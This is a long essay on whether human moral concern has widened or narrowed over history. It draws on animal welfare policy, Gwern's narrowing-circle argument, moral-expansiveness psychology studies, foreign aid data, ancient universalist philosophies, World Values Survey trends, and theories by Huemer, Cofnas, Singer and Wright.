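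Rabbits help to separate these causes, because people keep them as pets, in laboratories and on farms. The EU banned the sale of cosmetics tested on animals in 2013, when companies could already make new products from existing ingredients. It still has no timetable for ending rabbit cages on farms. The cost of reform might explain this difference, but how much people like the species can't, since both policies affect rabbits.

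### How far does concern depend on its price?

The history of whaling supports the view that people are kind to animals when it requires little sacrifice. By 1982, when the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling, petroleum and vegetable oils had replaced most whale oil. Most countries that voted for the ban had no whaling industry left, while Japan and Norway, which still had one, opposed it. Wealth has not made people spare animals. Haines, using FAO data, found that richer countries tend to kill more chickens per person (a correlation of 0.45). Habits and exports matter too. In 2021 Germany killed 8.7 land animals per inhabitant, while Brazil, a poorer country, killed 29.7.

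Some countries have accepted economic losses to protect animals. Britain banned narrow stalls for pregnant pigs in 1999, fourteen years before the EU restricted them, and its breeding herd shrank by almost half over the following decade. Disease and a strong pound caused part of the decline, but British farmers were also competing with cheaper pork from countries that still used stalls. FarmingUK's *British egg farmers face cheaper import threat under proposed cage ban* (2026) reports that egg farmers now fear similar competition from imports if cages are banned. The Netherlands, once among the world's largest producers of mink fur, voted in 2012 to close the industry and compensate its farmers.

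Switzerland banned battery cages in 1981, long before its neighbours, and gave farmers ten years to comply. But in 2022, 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a costlier proposal to end factory farming, which would have applied organic standards to every farm and to imports.

Total cost can also be a poor guide to what governments will do. The leaked EU draft puts the cost of ending both hen cages and the killing of male chicks at about 0.3 euro cents per egg, or 60 cents a year for someone who eats 200 eggs. Consumers would barely notice this, so it doesn't explain why the EU hasn't already finished the reform. Farmers, however, have to replace expensive buildings and are organised enough to resist. The draft therefore gives them twelve years, more than six times the usual lifespan of a hen in a commercial flock.

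## Has moral concern narrowed in some directions while it widened in others?

Enslaved people, children, disabled people and some animals all gained moral standing, but we can't tell from these gains whether other groups lost it. In *The Narrowing Circle* (2019), the essayist Gwern Branwen looked for groups that had.

The largest group to have lost moral concern is the gods. Greek cities consulted oracles on matters of state, and Herodotus tells of a messenger who met the god Pan. Pan complained that Athens had neglected him, and the Athenians made amends. People also felt obligations to the dead. When William of Wykeham, a bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, he provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely so that they would pray for his soul for ever. The college now has one chaplain and says two prayers a year for him. Branwen's other examples include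 sacred animals and places, family houses, fetuses and prisoners.

Branwen complains that believers in an expanding circle call each new addition moral progress, but when a being drops out, they say that it never existed or never mattered. Under that rule no loss can count, so history would seem to show expansion whatever had happened.

### Disbelief and neglect

Branwen's complaint is fair only where people still believe in the being they neglect. C. S. Lewis saw no moral advance in sparing witches we don't believe in. By the same reasoning, someone who stops sacrificing to Apollo because he no longer thinks Apollo exists has not become callous. Neither has a woman who stops putting out food because her cat has died, though her concern has narrowed if she stops feeding a cat she knows is alive and hungry.

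Branwen argues that moral concern for the gods has narrowed, because most people still believe in a god but act on that belief much less. In the Acts of the Apostles, a couple drop dead after keeping back from the church part of the price of some land, yet no Christian society seems to have made this a crime. Devotion has probably weakened among people who profess belief, but it is doubtful that people ever cared much about the gods for their own sake. Many worshippers sacrificed to win favours or avoid punishment, and Tacitus recorded the Roman maxim that offences against the gods are the gods' own concern. Some worshippers surely loved their gods, but much of the decline in devotion was a decline in fear.

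Wykeham's missing prayers also mostly reflect a change of belief, since Protestant reformers rejected purgatory in the sixteenth century. Wills are a better test because they record what the dead person wanted. The English common-law rule against perpetuities stops owners from tying up property forever. Peter Thellusson's attempt to leave a fortune to grow for his distant descendants led to a lawsuit that lasted 62 years and involved more than a hundred lawyers. But English judges established the rule in the seventeenth century to protect living heirs, when nearly all judges believed in an afterlife. Courts still enforce ordinary wills. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983, and other American states followed, largely to attract trust business.

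Branwen also mentions the Egyptian mummies that Europeans burned as fuel or ground into paint, and suggests that "there has never been a worse time to be dead". But Europeans did most of this before the twentieth century, and since 1990 American law has required museums to return Native American remains, so respect for the dead has increased in some ways and declined in others.

Fetuses are a different case, because both sides of the abortion dispute agree that they exist but disagree about whether, or from what stage, they are moral patients. Legal protection of fetuses and newborns has also gone back and forth. Early Roman law required fathers to kill badly deformed newborns, but later emperors banned infanticide. Britain punished abortion more severely from 1803 and permitted it widely from 1967, and in 2022 the US Supreme Court let American states ban it again. Branwen argues that if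 a fetus is a person, millions of abortions a year cancel out centuries of progress. Someone who gives a fetus no moral weight will see legal abortion as a gain for women. History can't settle which view is right, and it doesn't show a steady trend on either one.

Prisoners are the clearest example of narrowing, because nobody doubts that they exist and can suffer. American state and federal prisons held about 100 people per 100,000 inhabitants in 1970 and about 500 in 2008. Branwen cites a Justice Department estimate that 216,000 people suffered sexual abuse in American detention in 2008, though officials had confirmed only 935 incidents for that year. At least 50,000 men were in solitary confinement, which early Quaker reformers had abandoned because it drove prisoners mad. Rising crime and fear explain some of the harsher sentencing, and the imprisonment rate has since fallen by almost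 a third. Whether moral concern has narrowed also depends on the starting date. American prisoners became worse off after 1970, but a thief today is still much better off than one in 1770, whom an English judge could sentence to hang.

Gertler (2019), in *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, sorts such losses of moral concern by cause. He thinks it doesn't count against the expanding circle when people stop believing in beings they once cared about, or when they find new ways to exploit beings that never had much protection, such as farmed animals. But growing hostility towards a group, such as prisoners, does suggest that the circle can shrink.

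*The moral circle is not a circle* rejects the idea that moral concern has a single boundary. People's concern for an animal depends on its size, cuteness and intelligence and on whether they eat it, so concern can widen along one of these dimensions while it narrows along another. One commenter on the post objects that people never valued gods or sacred cows for their sentience, so ceasing to value them isn't evidence about whether concern for sentient beings has grown. Limiting the claim of expansion to sentient beings makes it clearer, and prisoners and chickens can still be counterexamples. But it also means judging the past by a criterion that has become popular only recently.

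### Why the past seems to lead to the present

Grading the past by present standards can create the appearance of progress even where there is none. Suppose a society takes a yes-or-no position on each of a hundred moral questions, and in every century each position has a 10 per cent chance of flipping for no good reason. People then judge their ancestors by counting the positions they share. The expected share after *k* centuries is:

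(1 + 0.8^*k*) / 2

On average, people would agree with their ancestors on 90 questions from one century ago, 82 from two centuries ago, 66 from five and 55 from ten. They would see a thousand years of moral progress toward their own views, although their society had only drifted. People living five centuries earlier would likewise have seen progress toward their own views.

The beings that dropped out of the moral circle are also the ones we find hardest to think of. Branwen describes an acquaintance who could not name any way the circle had narrowed, and attributes this to the acquaintance's atheism.

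One way around this is to apply an old standard instead of our own. Hierocles wanted people to treat distant strangers more like relatives, so he would probably have counted the end of the slave trade as progress. He might have disapproved of how many people now live far from their parents. But a historian who picks Hierocles because he sounds modern is still relying on present standards, and would need to try the standards of several old moralists, including some whose views we dislike.

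Another way is to choose the groups and outcomes before looking at the results. Hunger, beatings and early death are good outcomes to use because victims in any century would have recognised them as bad. It also helps to measure something costly that can fall as easily as it rises, such as the share of income people give to strangers. None of these methods is completely neutral, since someone still has to decide which beings to include, but all of them could show a decline.

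### Measuring one person's circle

Psychologists cannot survey people from the past, but they can test whether people who care more about outsiders care less about those close to them. The most widely used tool is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues introduced in *Moral Expansiveness* (2016). Participants place each of thirty entities in one of four zones. The inner circle, for those they feel personally obliged to protect, scores 3 points, the outer circle 2, the fringes 1, and anything outside the boundary 0. The total, which runs from 0 to 90, therefore reflects both how many entities a person cares about and how much.

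The thirty entities belong to ten categories of three, so each category can score up to 9. The table shows the averages for 117 Americans in the first study.

| Category | Average score out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Family and friends | 8.9 |
| In-group | 6.4 |
| Revered people | 5.4 |
| Stigmatised people | 5.4 |
| Out-group | 4.5 |
| Animals of high sentience | 3.9 |
| Environment | 3.5 |
| Animals of low sentience | 2.6 |
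| Plants | 2.5 |
| Villains | 1.1 |

The order looks much like Hierocles's rings with nature added, except that villains such as murderers score below plants. The researchers partly shaped this order by dropping participants who ranked villains above family or in-group members, assuming those participants had not taken the task seriously.

The average total was 44 in this study but 54 in the next, although both samples came from the same website. Each sample had almost 120 people, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. The scale is therefore better for comparing people within one study than for tracking a society over decades.

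In the second study, people with higher totals were more willing to put foreigners' needs before national ones (a correlation of 0.42) and to give a kidney to someone outside their family (0.25). These choices were hypothetical, but a later study in the series found a link between totals and actual volunteering.

The wording of a question can also change the size of the circle. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which people drew larger circles when asked whom to exclude than when asked whom to include. People asked to name three members of their circle also later reported a larger circle than people asked to name fifteen, probably because fifteen were hard to think of.

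### Is concern a fixed budget?

On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, people who showed more concern for their in-group also tended to show more for out-groups (a correlation of 0.64), and concern for family was almost unrelated to concern for out-groups (0.05). These scores don't show the pattern we would expect if each person had a fixed amount of concern, so that caring more about strangers meant caring less about someone else. But nearly everyone gave family the maximum score, which leaves little variation to detect, and the scale doesn't force trade-offs, because people can put all thirty entities in the inner circle.

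In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) tried both kinds of instruction. They first gave 131 Americans 100 "moral units" to divide among sixteen categories, from immediate family to all things in existence. Because the total was fixed, anyone who gave more to animals had to give less to people. More conservative participants tended to give a larger share to humans (r = 0.32).

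The researchers then let 263 other people hand out as many units as they liked. The correlation between conservatism and the share given to humans fell to 0.14, which accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Conservatives and liberals did not differ detectably in how much they gave in total, to humans or to nonhumans. This last result is weak because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10^53, and a few enormous totals can outweigh all the others. Both samples also had few conservatives (36 and 42).

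The first of these studies is also known for a heat map in which liberals' answers cluster in the outer rings. *Moral circles* (2024) explains that participants did two separate tasks, and that the map comes from the one in which they marked how far their circle extended. Someone who gave 90 units to family and one to trees in the other task could still have clicked on the ring for trees. The map is therefore easy to misread as showing that liberals care more about trees or rocks than about their families.

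Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested this more directly in *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*. They asked some participants to imagine leading a government committee for future generations. They asked others to imagine broken glass that would cut a child, and to consider whether it matters if the injury happens next week or in a century. A control group did neither.

In the first experiment, 1,582 Americans could express as much concern as they liked. Both exercises raised concern for future people without significantly reducing concern for family and friends. The committee exercise also raised concern for present-day out-groups, from 1.79 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 3. In the second experiment, another 1,588 people did the same exercises but had only 100 points to distribute.

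| Average points given to | Control | Committee | Broken glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and acquaintances | 65.9 | 61.4 | 62.8 |
| Strangers and people in need | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| Animals and plants | 14.6 | 16.4 | 15.8 |
| Future people and lifeless things (remainder) | 8.8 | 11.2 | 10.7 |

Because the total was fixed, someone had to lose points, so the loss itself is not evidence of how concern works. The more informative result is that the points came from those who had the most, while strangers lost none. The committee results need some caution because that group ended up with far fewer people than the others. More of its participants probably dropped out because they had to write a speech, and those who stayed may have been unusually public-spirited.

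Feeling more concern for some therefore doesn't mean feeling less for others, unless a study's instructions impose a fixed total. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* also provides evidence against a strict trade-off. It found that two groups of unusually altruistic people had wider moral circles than a comparison group, and that people who valued group loyalty more were more inclined towards fair and effective giving to others.

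Time and money are limited, however, and competition for them can shrink the moral circle. Crimston and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to grant an animal moral standing when its habitat was on valuable land. Marshall, Wilks and colleagues (2025) report in *When development constricts our moral circle* that young children have wider circles than older people in several domains. Competing demands might also help explain this difference, since adults have bills and dependants.

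### What rich countries give to strangers

Foreign aid is a useful check on what people profess, because it costs money, mostly benefits people who can't vote in the donor country, and can fall. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tracks aid from the 34 governments in its donor committee. Its *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the total at $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of the donors' national income. In 2024 it was $215.1 billion, or 0.34 per cent, according to an OECD press release (2026).

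Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1 per cent, the largest annual drop on record. Twenty-six donors cut their aid, but the United States caused three quarters of the decline by reducing its aid by 56.9 per cent. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent.

The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts that aid will fall a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to 0.23 per cent of national income. Direct aid to the poorest countries would then be at its lowest since the early 2000s. Otterstedt and De Fraia (2026) still used these figures in *Aid is shrinking* in late November. The OECD plans to publish final data for 2025 in December.

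The longer-term trend depends on the starting date, as it does for prisoners. Governments gave very little aid of this kind before the Second World War. But in the early 1960s rich countries gave about 0.5 per cent of national income, roughly twice today's share, so their aid has not kept up with their income.

Aid is an imperfect measure of concern for distant strangers, partly because some of it never reaches them. Donors spent $23.0 billion of the 2025 total on refugees inside their own borders, almost as much as the $23.5 billion they gave directly to the least developed countries. MiGAZIN's *AidWatch* (2026) reports that Concord, a network of European development charities, considers such figures inflated. Spending on refugees helps foreigners, but ones who now live in the donor countries.

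Strategic interests also affect where aid goes. If aid from EU institutions is included, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. Ukrainians and Sudanese were both in great need, but European governments had much more at stake in Ukraine. Aid fell for three years in a row after the Cold War, when rich countries had less need to win allies.

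Our World in Data's *Foreign aid given as a share of national income* notes that the totals also exclude military aid and most peacekeeping. They omit private donations and the money migrants send home as well. Government budgets can also change much faster than public attitudes. American aid more than halved in a year, but it is hard to believe that Americans' concern for foreigners fell by that much.

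The cuts do show how low a priority that concern can be. Aid grew by 38 per cent across the oil shocks of 1973–79 and kept rising through the debt crises of the 1980s, so hard times need not reduce it. Governments cut it in 2025 while economic growth was 1.7 per cent. The OECD lists pressure to reduce deficits and spend more on defence among the reasons, and SIPRI's *Global aid gap widens as major donors prioritize higher military spending* (2026) also describes major donors giving priority to military spending. If donors had kept giving the same share of national income as in 2025, aid would have risen by 1.4 per cent in 2026.

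## Have separate societies converged on wider moral concern?

Twenty-six governments cut their foreign aid in 2025. Many of them belong to the same military alliance, feared the same war and knew about one another's budgets, so it would be odd to count the cuts as 26 separate decisions that foreigners matter less. We should treat moral gains with the same caution. If a hundred countries ban a cruel practice, we can conclude little from the number until we know how many got the idea from someone else.

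Evidence of a convergent trend has to come from several societies that had little contact with each other before they changed in the same direction. Researchers also have to choose the societies before checking how they turned out. Otherwise they will leave out the ones that stayed the same or became harsher.

### A hundred bans and three origins

Suppose that a hundred countries have banned flogging in prisons. The numbers here are invented, but each route is a common one.

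| How the country came to ban flogging | Countries | Independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| A colonial ruler imposed the ban | 38 | 0 |
| The government signed a treaty that required it | 34 | 0 |
| A lender or trading partner insisted | 17 | 0 |
| Campaigners copied a neighbour's law | 7 | 0 |
| The country acted before any of this | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 3 |

Four countries acted early, but reformers in two of them were writing to each other, so those two count as one origin.

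The strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many of the societies changed independently. Suppose that a society left to itself is as likely to become harsher as milder. The chance that three independent societies would all become milder is 1 in 8, which could easily be coincidence, but the chance that a hundred would is 1 in 2^100, or less than one in a thousand billion billion billion. Anthropologists call the difficulty of telling independent cases from copied ones Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among hundreds of peoples, and the statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them had copied the same original.

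Three is a minimum. Some of the 34 treaty members might have banned flogging a few years later anyway, and some colonies had reformers of their own, but we can't assume they would have banned it. The same problem affects the abolition of slavery, which may have only one clear origin.

### Mohists, Buddhists and Stoics

The best candidates for independent origins are ancient, because the two ends of Eurasia had little contact then. In China, Mozi and his followers taught *jian ai*, or impartial care, from the late fifth century BC. They blamed war and theft on people caring only about their own state or family. In one of their arguments, a man leaving on a dangerous journey must entrust his family either to a friend who cares for other people's families as he does for his own, or to one who doesn't. The Mohists thought that even a man who scoffed at impartial care would choose the impartial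 friend. He probably would, but his choice shows that people want others to be impartial without showing that they have a reason to be impartial themselves.

In India, early Buddhists extended concern to every living being. The *Metta Sutta*, one of their best-known texts, asks people to feel towards all beings as a mother feels towards her only child. In Athens, Zeno founded the Stoic school around 300 BC. Stoics believed that all humans belong to one community because they share in reason. Hierocles later drew his rings from this tradition. The Stoics excluded animals because they believed animals lack reason. Chrysippus, who led the school in the third century BC, thought a pig had a soul only to keep its meat fresh, as salt does.

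Mohism almost certainly arose independently of Buddhism and Stoicism, since Buddhism reached China only around the first century AD. It is less certain that Buddhism and Stoicism arose independently of each other. Alexander's army entered India in 326 BC, a generation before Zeno began teaching, so ideas could have travelled west, though historians have found no clear borrowing. Jainism doesn't add another origin, because it developed alongside Buddhism in the same part of India. These traditions therefore have two or three independent origins, depending on whether Buddhism influenced Stoicism.

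These doctrines are also famous partly because modern readers agree with them. The same societies produced Mencius, the Confucian who accused Mozi of denying his own father; Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature; and the *Arthashastra*, an Indian manual that advises kings on conquest and assassination. Counting only the universalists would make ancient philosophers appear to have converged on universal concern even if they had not.

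### Did the doctrines change practice?

The Mohists tried hard to live by their principles. They became experts at defending small states against sieges, and Mozi is supposed to have walked for ten days to talk the king of Chu out of attacking a weaker neighbour. In another story, a Mohist leader's only son killed a man. The king offered to spare the son, but the father insisted on his execution because Mohist law required death for every killer. The school had little effect on the wars around it, which grew larger while it flourished. It died out not long after Qin conquered the last of its rivals in 221 BC.

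Buddhism led to more change, especially in the treatment of animals. Besides protecting many species, Ashoka arranged medical treatment for people and animals. But he kept the death penalty and did not give up the territory whose bloody conquest he regretted. As Buddhism spread, a sixth-century Chinese emperor pressed monks to give up meat, and in 675 a Japanese emperor banned eating cattle, horses, dogs, monkeys and chickens for part of each year. Buddhists were less consistent about slavery. Monastic rules barred slaves from becoming monks unless their owners freed them, and monasteries in China and Korea owned slaves.

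Stoicism had influential followers but produced few reforms. Seneca urged masters to dine with their slaves but owned many himself. The emperor Marcus Aurelius, also a Stoic, reportedly made gladiators fight with blunted weapons, but he left slavery in place and spent much of his reign at war. His predecessor, Antoninus Pius, punished masters who killed their slaves without cause and forced very cruel masters to sell their slaves. Stoic ideas may have influenced him, but he argued that such protection was in the masters' interest.

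So a few thinkers in separate societies arrived at concern for all of humanity or more, which counts against the idea that such concern is peculiar to modern Europe. But they disagreed about animals, and their societies did not later change in the same way. The Japanese and Chinese restrictions on meat came from a religion that had arrived from India, so they are also evidence of diffusion.

### How to test for convergence

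Researchers have tested for convergence more carefully in the history of love stories. For *The cultural evolution of love in literary history* (2022), Baumard and colleagues built a database of ancient fiction from 19 regions and 77 historical periods, covering 3,800 years. It shows that love became a more important theme in Chinese, Arabic, Persian, Indian and Japanese literature, in a rise similar to that in medieval Europe, where historians once thought the change had mainly occurred.

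Cultures use very different words for love, so the researchers counted plots instead, using Wikipedia's summaries of the works. These plots included love at first sight, tragic separation, faithful love and suicide for love, according to an interview on ENS's website, *Why is our love for love growing?* (2022). Love stories became more important in periods of economic growth, such as the Tang and Song dynasties in China and the Heian period in Japan.

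Prosperous periods might also have had more trade, and so more borrowed stories. To separate these possibilities, Hyafil and Baumard, in *Evoked and transmitted culture models*, developed a method that divides a region's culture into three parts:

culture now = inheritance from the past + influence of neighbours + effect of local conditions

A rise in love stories in Japan is evidence for local conditions if it happened when Japan grew richer, whatever its neighbours were reading, and evidence for borrowing if it came soon after a similar rise in China, whatever the state of Japan's economy. The method needs regions that are partly isolated. In simulations of fifty regions, Hyafil and Baumard could estimate the influence of neighbours well when each region had contact with about one in twenty of the others, but much less precisely when each had contact with about half. Their estimates of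 the effect of local conditions stayed fairly accurate in both cases. Today's countries are closer to the more connected case, which is one reason to look for convergence in older history.

The researchers also tested whether wealth caused the change. The heavy plough made some European soils much more productive than others, and regions with suitable soil later produced more romantic literature. Literature can't affect soil type, so this pattern can't be explained by romance making regions rich. But soil could have influenced literature in ways other than through wealth itself, since richer regions also had more courts and scribes.

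Individual stories spread by copying. *An evolutionary case for polygyny to counter demographic collapse* describes how the Norwegian king Haakon commissioned a Norse version of the French romance of Tristan in 1226, hoping to change his warriors' idea of love. A historian who counted only Norwegian books might mistake this for an independent development. The same article suggests that the romances spread by transmission but the desire to read them did not. *The evolution of romantic love in Chinese fiction*, by Zhong, Thouzeau and Baumard, partly supports this with evidence from a single tradition, in which romantic love was especially prominent in four widely separated periods between 618 and 2022. A single import from abroad would not easily explain why love went in and out of favour several times.

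Romantic love differs from moral inclusion, however, because it singles out one person, while a wider moral circle includes people one will never meet. A man can adore his wife and own slaves, and many readers of Roman, Abbasid and Heian love stories belonged to societies with slavery. Nearly all the surviving stories were also by and for the upper classes, and often by men for men. A similar test of moral concern would need something like laws on the treatment of captives, foreigners and animals, coded by people who did not know which periods were prosperous.

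### Surveys since 1981

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries the same questions since 1981. The political scientist Christian Welzel uses it to measure what he calls emancipative values, which favour individual freedom and equal opportunities over obedience and conformity. His index combines twelve questions into a score from 0 to 1. Three are about whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified, and three are about equality between men and women. The other six are about which qualities children should learn, such as independence and imagination, and how much say people should have in public life.

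Welzel (2021), in *Why the Future Is Democratic*, argues that these values are rising in every region, though at different speeds. He thinks that as people become more educated and secure, they want to make their own choices. They form these values when young and keep them for life, so a society changes as older generations die. He accepts that the rise is not inevitable and that governments such as China's and Russia's can slow it.

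*Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022) disputes the global rise in emancipative values. It compares the first and latest surveys in 29 countries that were not fully free in 1995. Their average score went from 0.35 to 0.36. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43 and Brazil from 0.37 to 0.47, but Bangladesh and Kyrgyzstan each fell by 0.09. Scores did rise in countries that were already democracies.

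Much of the disagreement is about how to estimate values for years without surveys. Suppose 25-year-olds in a country score 0.45 today and 65-year-olds score 0.35. If people never change their values, 25-year-olds forty years ago must have scored 0.35, and each new generation is more emancipative than the last. But if people become more conservative with age, the country may not have changed at all. According to the critics, Welzel attributes the whole age gap to generations and then adds an automatic increase for each year, so his estimates rise even where survey scores fell. His method also implies that values in Rwanda became more liberal during the decade of the genocide. A reply, *Why the Future Is Still Democratic* (2022), still reports a global rise across culture zones. Where surveys exist, though, their averages are better evidence than the reconstructed ones.

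In 2024 the psychologists Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested whether countries were becoming more alike, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. National averages moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. Rich Western countries moved away from the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more similar to one another.

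Countries can change in the same direction while the differences between them grow. Between about 2000 and 2020, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30. This is compatible with a shared pressure that acts more strongly in some places. It also helps explain why *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel, 2015) reported rising support for sexual freedom around the world, while Jackson and Medvedev found the most divergence on this topic.

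Other countries have moved in opposite directions. Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who thought obedience was an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan. If both countries were under a shared pressure towards emancipative values, something stronger must have pushed Pakistan the other way.

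The divergence may have slowed or stopped. In 33 countries surveyed in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values moved further apart between the first two decades, with no detectable further change in the third. The survey's eighth wave, planned for 2024 to 2026, should help show whether this has lasted.

This is only indirect evidence about the moral circle. None of the index questions on choice, equality and child-rearing mentions foreigners, other races or animals. A parent who wants an obedient child may care just as much about strangers as one who wants an imaginative child. Accepting abortion gives more weight to women's choices but, for anyone who thinks a fetus is a moral patient, less protection to the fetus. The questions about women and gay people are more relevant. Answers to them have changed a great deal in rich Western countries, but the surveys don't show the rest of the world steadily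 following.

### Huemer's argument from history

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that nearly every society has become more liberal over the past few centuries. By liberal he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence. He cites the decline of war, murder, torture, slavery, colonial rule and legal discrimination, as well as votes for women and the spread of democracy.

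Huemer thinks this trend can't be random drift, because the changes fit one moral outlook, have continued for centuries and have affected almost every country. If each country had changed for its own local reasons, their shared direction would be a huge coincidence. He argues that liberalism is correct and that people can gradually recognise moral truths, much as they do mathematical ones. In every age, a few people overcome some of the prejudices of their time. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions in the seventeenth century but still refused to tolerate atheists. Reformers tend to be thoughtful and influential, so they change their society's views a little, and the next generation of reformers builds on that change.

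Some of the trends are weaker than Huemer suggests. His figures for prehistoric violence come from sources that Pinker also used, so they have the same bias towards unusually violent sites. He also finds it hard to think of any issue on which attitudes have moved the other way, but American prisons after 1970 are an example. Still, the end of legal slavery and the end of open racial hierarchy are real, worldwide changes that need explaining.

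The larger problem is that he treats each country as independent evidence. He asks whether every country could have abolished slavery by coincidence. They did not, because Britain spent sixty years pressing other countries to act against the slave trade, and later abolitions often followed foreign pressure too. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster, whom Cofnas (2019) discusses in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, adds that societies that trade and share information naturally come to share values, since people tend to conform. On this view, the world became more liberal partly because its most powerful countries happened to be liberal.

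The issues are not independent either. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who organised the first American convention on women's rights in 1848, had met eight years earlier at an antislavery conference in London that refused to seat women as delegates. The campaign for women's votes drew arguments, tactics and members from the antislavery movement. Huemer is right that the reforms fit together, but reforms led by some of the same people would fit together whether or not those people's beliefs were true.

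*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the historical record as "change, not convergence". Convergence means that opinions vary less than before, and according to the post, it isn't obvious that they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago.

Cofnas agrees with Huemer that the trend has causes inside every society, but thinks those causes have nothing to do with moral truth. Most people dislike being beaten, robbed or ruled by tyrants, so they demand better treatment whenever they have the power. He thinks hunter-gatherers did this when they banded together against domineering leaders, and that farming later allowed rulers with armies to regain control. On this view, modern liberalism is partly a return to an older equality. People also find it easier to empathise with others as life becomes less violent.

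This explanation predicts that societies will change independently, and it fits slave revolts and campaigns for the vote. But wanting better treatment for oneself doesn't widen anyone's moral circle. Most slaveholding American colonists who demanded their own liberty in 1776 kept their slaves. For people and animals who can't make demands, Cofnas has to rely on empathy, and he admits that his account of how it grows is hard to test directly.

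### If moral change is contagious

Even if wider moral concern mostly spread from a few places, rather than being discovered separately by other societies, it could still have spread because people found the arguments convincing. When the United Nations drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta got "all men" changed to "all human beings" in its first article. She helped shape the text rather than passively accepting a Western one, but she had studied in England and taken part in a worldwide women's movement, so her work isn't an independent discovery.

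One way to tell persuasion from force is to see what happens after the pressure ends. Former colonies did not make slavery legal again when they became independent, which suggests that their people had come to reject it. But laws can survive through habit as well as conviction, and former colonies also kept many that narrowed moral concern. Britain made gay sex a crime in India in 1860, and the ban lasted until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2018, seventy-one years after British rule ended.

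Contagion also changes what we should expect in future. Suppose a society has a 1 per cent chance per century of inventing some wider form of concern by itself. An isolated society would have about a 5 per cent chance of doing so within five hundred years. If fifty such societies were in close contact and the idea always spread, all of them would have about a 92 per cent chance of adopting it in that time. The spread would look like a law of history to people inside the group, but it would be almost no evidence of what would happen in a society outside it.

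The calculation works equally well for ideas that exclude people. Germany's sterilisation law of 1933 drew on a model law by the American eugenicist Harry Laughlin, and several other European countries passed similar laws within a few years.

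## What drives the widening, and can it reverse?

Contact between societies explains how wider moral concern spreads, but not why people adopt it or why they sometimes give it up. Writers have proposed four main causes: reasoning, mutual advantage, security and political struggle. Several may have worked together, but concern would shrink under different conditions depending on the cause, so studying reversals is a good way to compare them.

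### Singer's escalator

People who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" persuades nobody else. A hunter who keeps the best meat needs a reason that would apply equally to anyone in his position, such as having tracked the animal for two days. By giving such a reason, he accepts that his interests don't count for more just because they are his. But "it benefits my tribe" seems just as bad a reason for raiding the neighbours, and Singer thinks reasoning people will notice the inconsistency. He compares reason to an escalator because someone who gets on meaning to go only a few metres will find it hard to get off before the end. He expected standards of conduct to become more impartial among any rational, social beings, even in "some remote galaxy", though he acknowledged that other constraints might be much stronger there.

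His best evidence is Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of race in the United States. Myrdal observed that people in open debate kept appealing to principles about all human beings, because they shared those principles with their opponents. He concluded, twenty years before the Civil Rights Act, that American society was moving quickly towards these principles.

Singer's other example is weaker. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there. The revolutionary assembly ended the practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's code then let foreigners inherit only if their countries gave the French the same right, and France dropped that condition in 1819. Singer sees the change as reason overcoming reciprocity, but supporters of the 1819 law also hoped to attract foreign capital.

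The main difficulty with Singer's argument is that the hunter has to convince only his own tribe, not the people it raids. Singer quotes a biblical law that let Israelites buy foreigners, but not fellow Israelites, as permanent slaves. He thinks reason eventually leads people beyond such rules, but they can avoid the inconsistency he describes by holding that every nation may put its own members first, since that rule applies equally to all nations. Singer would ask whether the rule serves everyone's interests, but this matters only to someone who already cares about everyone. People can also claim that outsiders don't reason at all, which is how Buchanan describes tribalism.

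Jetter (2025), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, searched 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000. Morally universal language became much less common in all five European languages studied, and in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. Words about reason tended to accompany both universal moral words and words about loyalty to a community, as we would expect if people use reason to argue for both. But word counts are a poor measure of concern, since universal language was more common when slavery was still legal in much of the world.

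If reasoning is the main cause, concern should shrink when governments silence critics or when people no longer have to justify themselves to anyone who disagrees.

### Trade and shared interests

The journalist Robert Wright adds to Singer's account in *Let the Good Times Roll* (Beliefnet, 2000). He thinks concern widens as more people enter non-zero-sum relationships, in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Greek cities used to massacre one another's men, but when Persia threatened them all, they needed one another to survive. Trade and nuclear weapons have since made people depend on one another over much greater distances. Wright concedes that choosing not to bomb someone isn't the same as empathising with them.

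The historian Thomas Haskell argued in 1985 that markets also change how people think. A merchant has to keep promises, plan months ahead and foresee the distant effects of what he does. Someone with these habits may realise that his own purchases contribute to a slave's suffering, and that he could do something about it.

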